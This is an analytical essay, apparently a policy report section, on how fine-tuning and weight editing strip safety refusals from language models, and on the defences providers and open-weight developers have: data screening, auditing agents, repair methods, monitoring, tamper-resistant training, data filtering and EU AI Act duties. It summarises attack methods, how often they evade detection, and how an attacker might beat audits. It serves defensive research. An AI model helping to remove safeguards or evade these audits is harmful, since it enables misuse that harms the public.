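OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages, according to its published schedule. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never used the service, and on 2 July it shut out those that hadn't run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can train new models until 6 January 2027. Their fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the underlying model. It will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both on 14 January 2027.

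OpenAI told developers by email that it was closing self-serve fine-tuning because newer models follow instructions much better and "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster" (quoted in Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). It didn't give safety as the reason, so the decision isn't evidence that OpenAI found the risk unmanageable, although closing the service does reduce the risk.

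Other companies have kept their services open. Sawers reported that, as of May 2026, businesses could still fine-tune Google's Gemini models through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon Bedrock. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud, extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for existing customers and for new ones who joined by 31 March 2026.

The age of the available models matters as much as the number of customers. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, uses GPT-4.1 models from April 2025 in its examples, and the company has said it won't add newer models during the closure. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 scores slightly higher than GPT-5, which came out after GPT-4.1. Someone who wants the most capable unrestricted model would therefore probably do better altering a recent open-weight model than fine-tuning GPT-4.1. That would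 change if a provider let customers fine-tune its newest and strongest models.

### Screening the training data

A provider can catch a harmful job before training begins by checking the customer's data. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4-generation models, the company scans the data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds any above a set severity level, the job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories. OpenAI rejects files with too many examples that break its usage policies, and files that seem intended to make a model break them.

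Such filters stop obvious attempts. In *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023) tried to fine-tune GPT-4 on sets of 10 and 100 harmful examples, and OpenAI's filter blocked both. It also blocked Zhan and colleagues' 340 examples, which had passed earlier, so OpenAI had presumably tightened the filter.

Datasets without harmful answers passed screening, but some of them still weakened GPT-4's refusals. Pelrine and colleagues gave each model 520 harmful requests and had an unaltered GPT-4 rate the responses from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The original model averaged 1.07. After fine-tuning on benign data, the average rose as high as 4.6, and 80.8% of the responses got the top score, up from 0.8%.

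The 4.6 came from test prompts with wording that encouraged the model to answer. Unaltered GPT-4 refused almost all of these prompts, so the fine-tuning clearly made a difference, but when the team made the requests plainly, only 3.5% of the altered model's responses got the top score. An ordinary user might not have noticed anything wrong with it. The effect also varied greatly with the data. One set of 1,000 benign examples raised the average only to 1.13, while another of 100 raised it to 4.36.

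The ratings don't measure the quality of the answers either. One of the other models often repeated the question or answered evasively, and Pelrine and colleagues suspected that its training had made it less helpful as well as less safe. Benign data can apparently weaken refusals without producing the capable, openly compliant model that Zhan and colleagues described.

A customer can also weaken a model's refusals by accident while adapting the model to its business. In the study behind the Stanford HAI brief, Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets reduced safety to some extent. The models that Zhang and colleagues trained on harmless data also lost some of their refusals. A filter for harmful content can't prevent this, because the data contains none.

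Screening the training data can't be relied on alone against deliberate attacks either. In a later paper, *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) assembled eight attacks that content moderation of the data did not detect.

Some customers complain that the filters block legitimate work. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Fine-tuning blocked*, a developer described a dataset that OpenAI accepted for GPT-3.5 but rejected for the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. The developer had checked it with OpenAI's public moderation tool at a very sensitive setting, and nothing was flagged. Another customer complained of spending time and money on a dataset that OpenAI blocked a month later. Nobody else can check what was in these files, and the posts don't show how common such errors are. But a customer who gets only a general error message has no good way to fix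 the data or contest the decision.

### Limits on the training itself

Removing refusals takes so few examples that a provider could not separate honest customers from attackers very well by requiring larger datasets or limiting the amount of training. OpenAI accepts as few as 10 examples, the number that Qi, Zeng and colleagues used on GPT-3.5. It recommends that customers start with 50 and reports improvements with 50 to 100, which is also enough to remove a model's refusals.

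A cap on weight updates would have to be extremely low to protect safety training, since six updates removed most of Llama 2 7B's refusals. Few customers could teach a model anything useful within that limit.

Changing how the model learns is more promising. Qi, Panda and colleagues preserved most refusals by penalising changes to the first few words of an answer. A provider can apply this penalty to every job because the customer doesn't control the training program. Honest customers would probably see only slightly worse results, since the models in that study still learned harmless tasks about as well as usual. The results might be worse for a customer who wants every answer to open in a particular way, since the penalty discourages changes to the opening words.

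However, that experiment used only two small models, and full-strength attacks defeated every defence that Hossain and colleagues tested. One defence did much better when they limited the attacker's training. A hosted service could impose such a limit, so these methods may be more useful to it than to the developer of an open-weight model.

### Tests of the finished model

Testing the finished model can catch lost refusals whether or not the customer meant to remove them. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories that the company tests in every fine-tuned model, including hate, self-harm, sensitive data and instructions for illegal acts. If a model fails too many questions in a category, OpenAI blocks its deployment and tells the customer which categories it failed. An honest customer can use that information to correct the training data, but an attacker could learn from it too.

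Microsoft simulates a conversation with the fine-tuned model and checks it for the same four kinds of harm as the training data. Customers can't change the pass marks, and they pay nothing for the training if the model fails. None of the four categories is specifically about weapons or computer crime, which are among the main worries about altered models.

Honest customers have had trouble with these tests too. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, one customer wrote that a model trained on a dataset for planning data analysis had passed, but a second model trained with the same data and settings had failed. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to stop this from happening again. Since the customer had apparently changed nothing, OpenAI's test had probably changed or broken.

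A fixed test can also miss a harmful model. All eight attacks that Egler and colleagues collected got past OpenAI's defences at the time, and several of the resulting models looked fairly safe when the team tested them on a standard set of harmful requests. Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. Because the team looked for attacks that are hard to detect, the results don't show what share of real attacks would get through.

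### Using a model as an auditor

Egler and colleagues wanted a test that could adapt to each fine-tuning job. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 access to the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned model, and had it investigate and rate the risk from 0 to 10. It could find something suspicious in the data and then prompt both models to see whether they behaved differently.

They tested the auditor on 13 models they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. Eight came from attacks and five from benign datasets, and the auditor examined each model 20 times with each combination of tools. The table shows the share of audits of the attackers' models that ended in an alarm. Lowering the threshold for an alarm raises this share but also causes more false alarms on the benign models, so the share depends on how many false alarms a provider will accept.

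| What the auditor could do | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Run a standard set of harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Read the training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Read the data and question both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, and adapt the standard requests to the data | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
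| Use every tool, including a summary of all the data | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Running the standard requests detected only 20.3% of these attacks at a 1% false alarm rate. Letting the auditor adapt the requests to what it had seen in the data raised detection to 47.7% at the same false alarm rate. This is a good reason for providers to combine data screening with testing of the finished model instead of treating them as separate filters.

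The headline detection rate of 56.2% is fragile. It comes with a false-alarm rate of 1%, which is a single false alarm in the 100 audits of benign models run for each combination of tools. Raising the threshold enough to avoid that alarm cuts detection to 6.2%. Even if the 100 audits were independent, one false alarm would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from almost zero to about 5%, and the audits covered only five models.

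Some of the false alarms were also reasonable. The auditor got a model trained on Alpaca, a common set of harmless instructions, to list ways to destroy property, so it had found a real weakness that the customer hadn't intended. In other cases it seems to have misjudged the data. For example, it gave high risk scores to a model trained on a protein dataset because it mistook the contents for false medical information. Egler and colleagues deliberately included difficult cases among the benign models, so ordinary jobs might produce fewer false alarms.

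Even a 1% false-alarm rate matters when a service is large. According to OpenAI, thousands of organisations trained hundreds of thousands of models after it introduced fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023. If 100 in every 100,000 jobs were malicious, then at the rates above the auditor would catch about 56 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only one alarm in 19 would be genuine. That would be tolerable if a person reviewed each alarm, but hard to justify if each alarm automatically closed the customer's account.

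An audit in which the auditor read the data and questioned both models took several minutes and cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the training. Egler and colleagues also tried running ten such audits and having another auditor review the results, which raised the detection rate with no false alarms from 5.6% to 49.4%. Ten audits would cost about $10, a little over 8% of the average training cost, plus the cost of the final review.

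Detection also depends on which model does the auditing. With access to the data and both models, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% of the attacks and Claude Sonnet 4 detected 20.3%, at a 1% false-alarm rate. Anthropic's stronger Claude Opus 4 was unsuitable because its safeguards kept it from engaging with some of the dangerous material, so auditing is one legitimate use for a model with fewer restrictions. Current models are much more capable than the ones in this study and might well detect more, but attackers would also adapt. The researchers tried to distract the auditor and failed, though they thought a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

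### Repairing lost refusals

Instead of rejecting a model that has lost some of its refusals, a provider could try to restore them. In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) sort more than thirty published methods into four families:

- **Patching the weights.** This takes seconds and needs no further training, but it requires the fine-tuned model and suitable reference models.
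- **Constrained retraining.** The provider repeats the fine-tuning with an added term that protects the refusals. This takes hours and requires the customer's data.
- **Unlearning.** Further training makes the model worse at producing specified harmful material. Someone has to collect that material first, along with examples of what the model should keep.
- **Steering.** A program adjusts the model's activations while it runs and leaves the weights alone.

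The provider of a hosted service has the original model, the fine-tuned model and the training data, so it could use any of these. A customer without the weights can do little except add examples of appropriate refusals to the training data.

There is some evidence that a patch can improve safety without much damage. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) examined eight public variants of Llama 3.2 1B, which scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than Meta's instruction-trained version. The researchers estimated a direction associated with safety from the instruction-trained model and used it to adjust the variants' weights, the reverse of editing weights to remove safety training. This raised the average safety score by about 8.5 points, with little change in general ability or unnecessary refusals.

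The 4.9-point average loss overstates the effect of ordinary fine-tuning, because one of the eight variants was the pretrained model, which had never had safety training. Without it, the average loss is about 3.1 points. Another variant had its refusals deliberately removed, yet its safety score was only 1.9 points lower than the original's. The score may therefore not be very sensitive to lost refusals, at least in such a small model, so it is hard to tell how much a gain of 8.5 points would reduce risk.

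The patch worked less well on a second family, based on Qwen3 1.7B. The main problem with those variants was that they refused too many harmless requests; they hadn't become less safe on average. The patch's safety gains came with a larger increase in unnecessary refusals and a larger loss of general ability. Seth and colleagues caution that a higher refusal rate doesn't show whether a model is refusing the right things. If a customer had fine-tuned a model to answer legitimate security questions, the patch might make it refuse them again.

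Han and Takahashi do not claim that their patch would withstand an attacker who knew about it and adapted. For now, the case for repair is stronger when fine-tuning removes safety training by accident, because the customer then has no reason to resist the repair.

### Monitoring in use

Even if an attacker has removed every refusal, the provider can still filter each request and answer. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes such a system for GPT-5. A classifier rates the risk of each request, and an organisation whose requests repeatedly exceed a high threshold gets an error and a warning by email. If the high-risk requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access. OpenAI may also hold back an answer while it runs further checks.

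OpenAI currently applies these restrictions to suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. It describes them for GPT-5, not for fine-tuned versions of older models, although it runs some kind of safety checks on all fine-tuned models. Someone who had altered a model for fraud or harassment might attract less attention than someone asking about pathogens.

OpenAI can block a business that builds on its models because of what the business's users do. To limit this, it encourages businesses to attach an anonymous identifier to each user, so that it can block one person instead of the whole organisation. The identifiers are optional, and OpenAI says it currently can't lift a block on an individual identifier, which is harsh on anyone it blocks by mistake. It also asks businesses to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

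Monitoring also reduces privacy, because the provider has to inspect what people write. It acts late, too. A classifier that blocks a dangerous answer before the user sees it prevents the harm, but a warning after several answers may not. However, monitoring can catch attacks that every earlier check missed, because it works regardless of how the model lost its refusals.

### How widely to offer access

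Providers and customers who argue for customisation say that instructions alone aren't enough. Microsoft's *Beyond the Prompt* says that fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, while careful prompts and retrieved documents don't. Microsoft sells fine-tuning, so it has an interest in that view, but some customers share it. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a forum user who creates fictional characters with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 reports that prompts and retrieval couldn't produce a consistent personality.

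OpenAI says newer models have made most fine-tuning unnecessary. According to Sawers, Rinat Abdullin, who runs an AI consultancy, said on LinkedIn that fine-tuning works but takes too much time and money compared with the alternatives. Both may be right about most businesses, but some would still need fine-tuning, and they can't demonstrate that need by citing average demand.

Researchers have a separate case for access to fine-tuning. Pelrine, Zhan, Egler and their colleagues all found weaknesses by fine-tuning OpenAI's models through its own service. Once that service closes, outsiders will need OpenAI's permission to repeat such tests. A provider can invite researchers in, as OpenAI did for the original GPT-4 study, but it then decides who may look for faults in its product. Nikolić and colleagues ask for access to helpful-only models, which would at least let outside researchers measure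 what safeguards hold back.

Wider access may also help smaller companies compete. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, says that a few companies such as Cursor and Cognition are training models more than ever, with their own specialists and large clusters of chips, while most others have given up training. If hosted fine-tuning disappears, companies without those resources will lose one way to catch up. They could still fine-tune open-weight models, using methods such as LoRA to keep costs down. Attackers can do the same, which limits how much safety a provider gains by turning customers away.

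Verified access would let a provider keep the service open to people whose identity and purpose it has checked. Tiered access would also give more freedom to those who pass stricter checks. OpenAI already does something like this outside fine-tuning, through a special access programme that offers a less restricted version of its services to life-science users who meet its criteria. For fine-tuning, it instead kept access open to customers who had used the service recently, whatever they had used it for.

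The best argument for verification is that it makes the other controls more effective. Suppose an audit catches each malicious job with an independent probability of 56.2%, and customers whose jobs fail face no penalty. An attacker who submits five jobs then has a 94% chance of getting at least one past the audit (1 − 0.562⁵ ≈ 0.94). If the first detection instead leads to a ban that the attacker can't escape by opening another account, that chance falls to 43.8%, because the first job has to succeed. Some kinds of attack are much easier to detect than others, so repeating the same one would help the attacker less than this calculation implies.

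Verification can shut out legitimate customers such as students, independent researchers and small firms, who may lack the institutional credentials that reassure a provider. A provider that bans people for a single alarm will also ban some honest customers. Verification does not prevent accidental damage either. A hospital or bank can pass every identity check and still weaken a model's refusals by training it on harmless data, so a provider would have to test the finished model even if it trusted all its customers.

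## What follows for releasing model weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up every control available to the provider of a hosted service. Anyone can fine-tune the model on any data, as often as they like, and run it without filters, and the developer can't take the weights back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, outside evaluators found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI returned to the previous version. OpenAI can't do the same with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

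### Judging a model without its refusals

Once somebody removes the refusals from an open-weight model and shares the altered copy, other people can use a version that doesn't refuse. The published version still refuses, but thousands of altered models are available, so people can easily use one of those instead. A developer deciding whether to release a model should therefore assess what the model could do if it didn't refuse.

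The developer also shouldn't count on the removal of safety training to make the model less capable, since the best altered versions have kept nearly all of their ability at ordinary tasks. There is less evidence about how well they do the tasks that the original model refuses. A developer is better placed than anyone to collect more, because it can train a helpful-only version of its own model and have specialists test it.

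OpenAI did something similar for gpt-oss, and Casper and colleagues consider tests of tampered models necessary for judging the real risks of a release. Reassuring results are provisional, though. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a test gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, because a stronger attack may exist. The weights will still be available if someone later finds one, so a developer needs a margin of safety.

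A developer can also release a model in stages. According to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the EU's code of practice for AI developers gives the example of starting with hosted access for registered users and opening up further if monitoring goes well. The developer may then discover unexpected uses while it can still respond. But it learns little about what altered versions can do unless customers can fine-tune the model during the hosted stage.

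### Training that resists tampering

The decision would be easier if refusals survived tampering. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so defences can realistically aim only to make the work too burdensome for most attackers. TAR, the defence described earlier, does this by simulating attacks during training. Another defence, SEAM, is designed to shape the weights so that training on harmful examples also damages the model's general ability. If it worked against every attack, attackers could no longer remove the safeguards and keep nearly all of the model's ability.

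Full-strength fine-tuning defeated every defence that Hossain and colleagues tested. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) identified a more basic problem with such defences, which is that a pretrained model already has much of the knowledge relevant to harmful behaviour, so an attacker may only need to elicit it. The defences try to obstruct learning during the attacker's fine-tuning because they assume that the model learns harmful behaviour at that stage.

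To test this, they attacked defended models with known methods that don't use fine-tuning. Weight editing was the more effective one. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, with harmful answers measured on one set of requests.

| Version | Harmful answers, original | Harmful answers, best of 96 edits | MMLU, original | MMLU, one edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 13% | 85% | 68.0 | 67.0 |
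| SEAM | 2% | 73% | 63.0 | 61.5 |
| TAR | 5% | 26% | 47.4 | 48.4 |

SEAM did little to stop weight editing because its penalty depends on harmful training, which editing doesn't involve. Editing lowered the model's MMLU score by 1.5 points, less than the 5 points the model had already lost when SEAM was applied. TAR resisted editing better, but applying it had lowered the score by more than 20 points before any attack.

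The "best of 96" column overstates how often any one altered model would give a harmful answer, because Kuo and colleagues edited each model in 96 ways and counted an attack as successful if any version gave one. With a single version chosen in advance, the rate was 58% for SEAM and 6% for TAR. TAR resisted less well on another set of requests, where a single edit raised its rate from 4% to 30%.

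Kuo and colleagues also propose a defence that simulates weight editing during training. Adding it to TAR reduced the rate of harmful answers from 83% to 67% after weight editing and from 50% to 43% after fine-tuning. An attacker would still get harmful answers to a large share of requests. Kuo and colleagues suggest that robust safety will require removing the harmful knowledge itself.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

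It is easier to keep knowledge out of a model than to remove it later. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the British government's AISI and Oxford, pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. They used unfiltered text for one model and removed documents related to biological threats for the others.

A program flagged every document with at least two terms from a list of specialist biology vocabulary. The strictest filter discarded all of them, which made up 8.4% of the main training set. A milder filter used a small classifier to keep harmless documents in the final stage of training, so it removed about 5% of the documents at that stage instead of 9%. This two-step filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

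The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on WMDP's biology questions but about equally well on general tests. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the filtered subjects. That is about 3,500 times as much as Zhan and colleagues used on GPT-4. They report that the filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps, over ten times as long as models protected by later training did.

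Fine-tuning on mediocre data can restore a model's willingness to answer, but not facts that the data doesn't contain. To restore those facts, an attacker needs training data written by a model or person who knows the subject.

This changes what an attack costs. The computation for O'Brien and colleagues' attack took 17 hours on two processors, or about $100 if each costs $3 an hour. But the WMDP data and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, whereas Zhan and colleagues estimated that their training responses cost $2. O'Brien and colleagues expect truly dangerous material to be even harder to collect, though they did not measure how data quality affects the attack. If a knowledgeable, unrestricted model is already available, an attacker can use it to write the data or ask it the original question directly.

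A higher score after fine-tuning doesn't prove that a model has regained the missing knowledge. In one failed experiment, the team added false documents about biological threats to the training data, hoping to make the models more ignorant, but the documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The models may have become familiar enough with the subject to pick plausible options. Scores rose even though the team had removed questions that models could answer from the options alone, a precaution they took because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on the original WMDP biology test.

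### How much protection filtering gives

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Adding a defence that disrupts the model's processing of such text prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied passages. The added danger may be limited when the information is easy to find, since a person could read the passage without the model. It is greater if the model can combine many sources or explain them to a novice, but these tests did not measure either ability.

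Researchers also disagree about whether filtering slows relearning as much as it seemed to. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, point out that the same model can have different but mathematically equivalent sets of weights. These sets give identical answers but respond differently to further training, so a model may seem hard to retrain only because its weights are in a form that responds poorly to training.

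They tested this on the models that O'Brien and colleagues had released, which they fine-tuned briefly on WMDP biology questions. On held-out questions, the unfiltered model scored 60.0% and the filtered one 45.3%. Rewriting the filtered model's weights in an equivalent form before fine-tuning raised its score to 54.0%. They conclude that filtering may give little or no resistance to fine-tuning once the form of the weights is taken into account.

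That conclusion is too strong for these figures. On the questions used in training, the rewritten filtered model matched the unfiltered one, at about 69%, but that could partly reflect memorisation. On the held-back questions, rewriting closed about 60% of the gap. The remaining 6 points could be due to chance, since each figure averages only three runs, or to knowledge the filtered model lacked.

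Rosati and colleagues construct a mathematical case in which a model has no information about the right answers yet learns them in a single training step. Their argument is sound on its own terms, and it means that showing the information is absent doesn't prove that relearning will be slow. But the attacker in their case has the right answers to train on. The argument concerns how fast a model learns from good data and gives no reason to think that a weak generator could supply the missing information.

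Developers may be able to make relearning slower still. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for harmful knowledge. They filtered medical text out of the pretraining data and also periodically trained the model to be worse at predicting it. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. The effect is large, but the model was small and was tested on predicting medical papers, which is easier to measure than useful medical ability.

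It is unclear how well these results apply to leading models. O'Brien and colleagues' models were weaker than other open models of their size and had not been trained as assistants. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work by Rathi and Radford in which filtering reduced ability on the removed subject more in larger models, but the largest model tested had only 1.8 billion parameters. In OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, halving some of the biology text made little difference. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filtering matter, and developers seldom publish them.

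Filtering is also harder to apply to computer security than to biological weapons. Attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, so a model that had never learned how software fails would be of little use to the people who repair it.

### Why filtering doesn't teach refusal

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tried to build safe behaviour into a model during pretraining, instead of keeping it ignorant of particular facts. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, gave them ordinary safety training, and then fine-tuned them on harmless maths problems to see whether the safety training would last. After this fine-tuning, the model pretrained on ordinary web text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests.

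Pretraining on only the safest pages raised the rate to 43.8%. Maini and colleagues suggest that the model hadn't learned how to respond to harmful material because its pretraining data contained none. Adding harmful pages rewritten with explanations of their dangers lowered the rate to 33.6%. Adding examples of refusals brought it to 25.1%, and adding lessons about why certain acts are wrong brought it to 20.0%. The full method, which also marks harmful passages with a tag that a program can use to steer the model's answers, lowered the rate to 8.4%.

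These results are encouraging for customers who want to fine-tune a model on harmless data without losing its refusals. They don't show that the model would resist an attacker, because Maini and colleagues did not fine-tune it on harmful examples. O'Brien and colleagues attacked versions of one of their filtered models, and these did not consistently resist better than unfiltered ones.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply. This fits the elicitation account. A model can learn to comply from almost any examples of helpfulness, so a developer could not prevent it by removing a small set of documents.

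Filtering also gives developers the power to censor. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use AI safety methods, warns that a model can't produce information missing from its training unless someone supplies it later. Filtering could remove a model's knowledge of a massacre or a banned political party. People who download the weights would have trouble restoring that knowledge, for the same reason an attacker would.

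Researchers and other legitimate users may also need the knowledge that filtering removes. For closed models, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests giving the public a filtered version and trusted users a complete one. A developer could make the complete version fairly efficiently by training the filtered one on the missing material, which would be expensive for an attacker. A developer could also publish only the filtered version's weights and keep the complete version on its own servers.

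### Legal duties in the European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. The Act covers models offered for download as well as hosted services, including those from companies outside the EU.

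Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a model doesn't usually become its provider. They do only if the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original. If they can't find out or estimate how much computation that was, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for most models and a third of 10²⁵ for the most advanced.

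Safeguard removal falls far below those limits. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. Three passes over Zhan and colleagues' 87,743 tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model would therefore take about

$$6 \times (70 \times 10^9) \times (3 \times 87{,}743) \approx 1.1 \times 10^{17}$$

operations. The lower limit is about 300,000 times as high. Even the fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* used only 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, and weight editing requires no training at all.

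The limit on computation is therefore a poor way to identify dangerous modifications, although it exempts thousands of harmless ones from paperwork. The law firm Freshfields explains that the limit is a proxy for whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing a powerful model's refusals could plausibly change its systemic risk. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so someone who publishes an altered model is unlikely to face a provider's duties.

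A modifier who exceeds the limit normally has to document only the changes. But if the original is a model with systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties for such models, according to the *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks.

So for most altered models, only the original developer has duties under the Act. Open-source developers are exempt from some documentation requirements unless their model poses a systemic risk. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations are presumed to pose such a risk, and the Commission can also designate smaller ones. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them against attack, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission was due to start enforcing developers' duties, with fines if necessary, on 2 August 2026. Developers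 of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signatories must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model with systemic risk on the market. They also agree that the assessment should consider reasonably foreseeable conditions of use, and recognise the importance of cooperating with people who modify the model. Safeguard removal is plainly foreseeable for an open-weight model, so an assessment that tested only the version with its safeguards intact would be hard to defend.

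The experts who led that chapter's drafting expected it to cover only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models may soon exceed 10²⁵ operations, and urged the Commission to focus on risks specific to the most advanced models. That focus would spare smaller developers a heavy burden, but it could also exempt open-weight models that are a few months behind the leaders, even though their developers can't withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous.

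### The dispute over open release

Supporters of open release can cite much of the research described so far. Outsiders could test safeguard removal on dozens of models because they had the weights, while the GPT-4 study depended on OpenAI's permission. Casper and colleagues are frank about the risks, but they also credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier.

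Open weights also matter for privacy and competition. A hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company, and a small firm can adapt a model that it could never afford to develop. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model can keep using it for as long as they like, whereas OpenAI's fine-tuning customers will lose their models when OpenAI retires the underlying ones. The fact that released weights can't be recalled is therefore a benefit for honest users as well as a danger.

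The case against release is strongest when a model could help someone cause very serious harm, because the people harmed may have gained nothing from the model and the developer can't undo the release. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A developer that is unsure about a model can wait and release it later, though researchers and firms that would have used it must then do without it in the meantime.

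Developers often argue that a new model adds little risk if similar ones are already available. This is reasonable if the comparison is fair, which requires fine-tuning both models to remove their refusals. OpenAI did this only for gpt-oss. The argument doesn't apply to a release that is clearly ahead of its predecessors, as Kimi K3 was in the simulated network attack.

Even fair comparisons between a new model and its latest rival can miss a gradual increase in dangerous ability. Suppose each new open-weight model scores 3 points higher than the last on a test of that ability, and each developer reasonably calls the increase small. After ten releases the total increase is 30 points, which nobody decided was acceptable. Developers could see this increase by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline.
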